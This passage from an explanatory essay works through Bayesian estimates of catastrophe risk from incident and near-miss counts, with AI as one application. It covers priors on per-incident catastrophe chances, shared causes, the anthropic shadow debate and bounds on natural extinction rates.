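| Harmless incidents in the year | α + β = 50 | α + β = 1 | α + β = 0.5 |
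|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.50% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 0.50% | 0.26% |

A year with no incidents halves everybody's estimate of the incident rate and provides no evidence about how an incident would end. Four harmless incidents in a year raise everybody's estimate of the incident rate from 1 to 2.5 a year, but their estimates of p fall by very different amounts, from 1% to 0.93% for the person with α + β = 50, 0.20% for the person with 1 and 0.11% for the person with 0.5.

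The person with α + β = 50 already knows about as much about how incidents end as someone who has studied fifty of them. They are 95% sure that fewer than 4% become catastrophic. They expected four more incidents to be harmless, so they mainly learn that incidents are more frequent than they thought, and they become more worried.

The person with α + β = 0.5 knows almost nothing about how incidents end. Most of their 1% comes from a small chance, about 0.9%, that more than half of all incidents end in catastrophe. A harmless incident is strong evidence against that, so it lowers their estimated catastrophe rate even though it raises their estimate of how often incidents happen. The two people can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same near-miss without either making a mistake. To settle their disagreement, they would have to compare what each knew beforehand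 about how often incidents happen and how they end.

For the person whose α + β equals a (both are 1), the two effects cancel exactly. The rates of catastrophes and harmless incidents are then independent, so counting one kind of event gives no information about the rate of the other. The catastrophe rate has a gamma(α, b) prior. Analysts who update a gamma prior using only the number of catastrophes implicitly assume this independence.

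If the year's only incident had become a catastrophe, all three people would have raised their estimates of the catastrophe rate, to 2.9%, 50.5% and 67% a year.

### Finding the chance per incident

The prior for p is hard to justify for AI because no incident has yet become a catastrophe. One approach is to estimate p from the size of the losses. In the model by Carpenter and colleagues, each event has a random loss, and p is the chance that this loss exceeds the threshold for a catastrophe.

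The answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution of losses. Suppose the average incident costs $10 million and the threshold is $1 billion. Under an exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues use in their simplest case, p is exp(−100), or effectively zero. Now suppose every incident costs at least $10 million and the frequency of losses above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, as Steinhardt found for the deadliest disasters in history. Then p is 1%.

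Analysts can also study a single incident by altering its details until it produces an extreme loss, as Woo (2021) suggests in *Counterfactual Disaster*. They could then judge how likely those alterations were. An incident that would have needed one unlucky coincidence to become a catastrophe is much more worrying than one that would have needed five, although the beta update counts them equally.

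### When incidents and catastrophes share a cause

The two-stage formula assumes that r and p are independent. They may not be, because careless development could make incidents both more frequent and more dangerous.

The person in the first worked example gives a 10/11 chance to a safe case with a catastrophe rate of 0.1% a year and a 1/11 chance to a dangerous case with a rate of 10%. Suppose the safe case averages one incident a year, of which one in 1,000 becomes catastrophic, and the dangerous case averages four a year, of which one in 40 does. A year with four harmless incidents is almost 12 times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, and would raise the estimated catastrophe rate from 1% to 5.4%. A year with no incidents would instead lower it to 0.15%. If this person had looked only at catastrophes, a year without one would have lowered the estimate only to 0.92%.

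When there is a shared cause, incident counts can be much better evidence than the absence of catastrophes. An analyst with the same separate beliefs about r and p who ignored the link between them would start at 0.40% and reach only 0.80% after the four incidents.

The values of r and p can also move in opposite directions. If companies start reporting minor incidents that could never have become catastrophes, r rises and p falls, while the catastrophe rate stays the same.

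The value of p also depends on how people use the system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average size of the harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They assume that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the chance of a failure causing harm from 90% to 15%, which would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million.

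That figure is only an illustration, because Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% chance of failure by treating the loss that happened as if it were the average loss, and one accident cannot establish an average. But their formula shows why a record of harmless incidents can go out of date. If the incidents stayed harmless because people were monitoring the agents, they provide little evidence about unmonitored agents.

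Srivastava and Sah also assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation, but they give two reasons it might. Developers may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, which would make failures rarer. Those systems may also make more decisions and so run into more unusual cases.

An incident can also prompt repairs that make a catastrophe less likely. For the person with α + β = 50, four harmless incidents raised the estimate to 2.3%. If each incident led to a repair, each repair would have to cut the catastrophe rate by about 32% to bring the estimate back to 0.50%, the level after a year with no incidents.

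People don't always make the repairs. Woo describes a terrorist plot that had a real chance of succeeding, about six years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The airline industry could have responded by changing its hijacking protocol to keep attackers from taking control of a cockpit, but it didn't, and the plot had no effect on American terrorism insurance either. Woo also warns that people who have lived through a dangerous event can become complacent.

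### Do repeated near-misses show that they were not near?

A forum post, *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, argues that a long series of near-misses is reassuring in one respect. Suppose that either 50% or 5% of high-risk years end in catastrophe. The chance of twenty high-risk years in a row without a catastrophe is less than one in a million if the figure is 50%, but 36% if it is 5%. After twenty such years, it is reasonable to conclude that the near-misses were less likely to end in catastrophe than they seemed.

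Near-misses also show that high-risk years are common, so the post does not conclude that the overall risk is lower. It starts by giving equal weight to every possible value of the chance that a year is high-risk, and of the chance that a high-risk year ends in catastrophe. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 2.3% if none of the twenty was high-risk, 3.9% if five were, and 4.3% if all were.

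This rise follows from the priors, which correspond to a = 1 and α + β = 2. By the rule above, near-misses must then raise the estimate and can at most double it. The post's general formula for other starting estimates also keeps a at 1 and α + β at 1 or above, so it could not have shown near-misses lowering the overall risk, even though they do lower it for people who know very little about how near-misses end.

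*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* argues, more alarmingly, that the frequency of near-misses suggests a global catastrophe within the next 50 to 100 years if safety doesn't improve. It adds that many near-misses are still classified. A reader replied that the world has changed too much since the 1950s for such a forecast to work. Those changes could have raised or lowered the risk, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in the forecast, but not to be more optimistic.

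Secrecy complicates the reassuring argument too. A reader commenting on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* puts less weight on the historical record because unknown close calls could make it look very different. Recent close calls have had less time to become public, so an apparent decline may be partly an illusion. But hidden near-misses also ended without catastrophe, so learning of them would raise the estimated catastrophe rate only for people with α + β above a.

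A run of near-misses can at least test estimates of how likely each was to end in catastrophe. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If eight crises each had a one-in-three chance of war, all eight would pass peacefully only about 4% of the time. So if historians found eight crises that seemed as dangerous as that one and ended without war, the typical chance of war in them was probably lower than Kennedy's estimate.

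### If nobody would be left to count

Nobody could find their own species' extinction in the record, so some researchers conclude that humanity's survival so far is no evidence about the risk of extinction.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers a volcanic eruption so large that humans have only a 10% chance of surviving it. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive. People exist afterwards only in these two cases, so the chance that an eruption happened, given that people still exist, is 5/55, or 9.1%. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

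The gap is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the part of history that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*. They use this idea to criticise the physicists Hut and Rees's argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived more energetic collisions from cosmic rays for about 4.5 billion years.

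Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but argues that it doesn't solve the analyst's problem, which is to infer the true chance of an eruption from how often eruptions happened. The factor shows how often survivors would find eruptions if the true chance were 50%.

For example, suppose an eruption can happen at most once per generation, and the eleventh generation finds evidence of exactly one. The table compares a true chance of 1 in 11 per generation, which matches the record, with one of 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

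| | True chance 1 in 11 | True chance 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all eleven generations | 39% | 0.14% |
| Exactly one eruption, if humans survive | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. This effect worried Ćirković and colleagues. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 11. Together, survival and the record favour 1 in 11 by a factor of 72, which is also the factor we would get if eruptions had never threatened anybody's survival.

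A more general model in the same paper by Ćirković and colleagues supports Thomas on this point. It is a version of the two-stage model, with N periods in which a disaster can happen and uniform priors on both the chance of a disaster and the chance that it is lethal. After k disasters that humans survived, the mean estimate for the chance of a disaster is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule with no correction for survival. After 100 periods without a disaster, the estimated chance of a lethal disaster in the next period falls from 25% to 0.49%, so in this model a past without disasters is evidence even about the risk of extinction.

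Evidence from survivors can still be misleading in other settings. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten living centenarians anyway. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

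Thomas argues that humanity's record is informative by imagining an observer on Mars who was never in danger from volcanoes on Earth. She can clearly learn about the eruption rate from the Earth's long survival. A person on Earth with the same information differs from her only in knowing that they are on Earth rather than Mars, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change their estimate of the rate.

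This argument assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people exist, which Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute. When Rose (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers tested it under two rival rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists in the actual world. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they also give more weight to possible worlds with more people.

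The commenter trammell considered a world that lasts at most two years, with an extinction risk after the first year that is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Someone alive in the second year should give the higher risk a 36% chance under both the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, which is also the ordinary Bayesian answer. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet. The self-sampling assumption then gave 39% and the self-indication assumption still gave 36%, so any anthropic shadow was small. Survival would provide no evidence only if people compared themselves solely with others at the same stage of history, and trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

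### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to estimate an upper bound on the rate of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about one in a million. They therefore consider an annual risk above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible.

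They then checked whether the anthropic shadow could weaken these bounds. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language and science, so anyone able to study the record would necessarily find a long one. In their simplest model, that ability appears at random at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and they would look back on a short history.

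The bounds fail only if science needs an almost fixed length of time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, every scientist would look back on at least that many years of survival, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. If extinctions happened every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in 200 million, and it would be odd to accept that we were that lucky while ruling out that science could have started early.

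Thomas thinks they conceded too much. Their correction takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become scientists, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including this evidence in the calculation eliminates the correction, even if developing science always takes 200,000 years. Both papers therefore support the original bounds, for different reasons.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked at records that people could have observed in any case. The bounds are consistent with the highest estimate they cite for typical mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and with *Homo erectus* having lasted more than 1.7 million years.

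The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI. For AI, whether survival counts as evidence currently makes very little difference, because the period of exposure is so short. The earlier prior for a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 had a = 1 and b = 666 years. If the catastrophe is extinction, three more years of survival lower the estimate from 0.150% a year to 0.149% if survival counts as evidence, and leave it unchanged otherwise.
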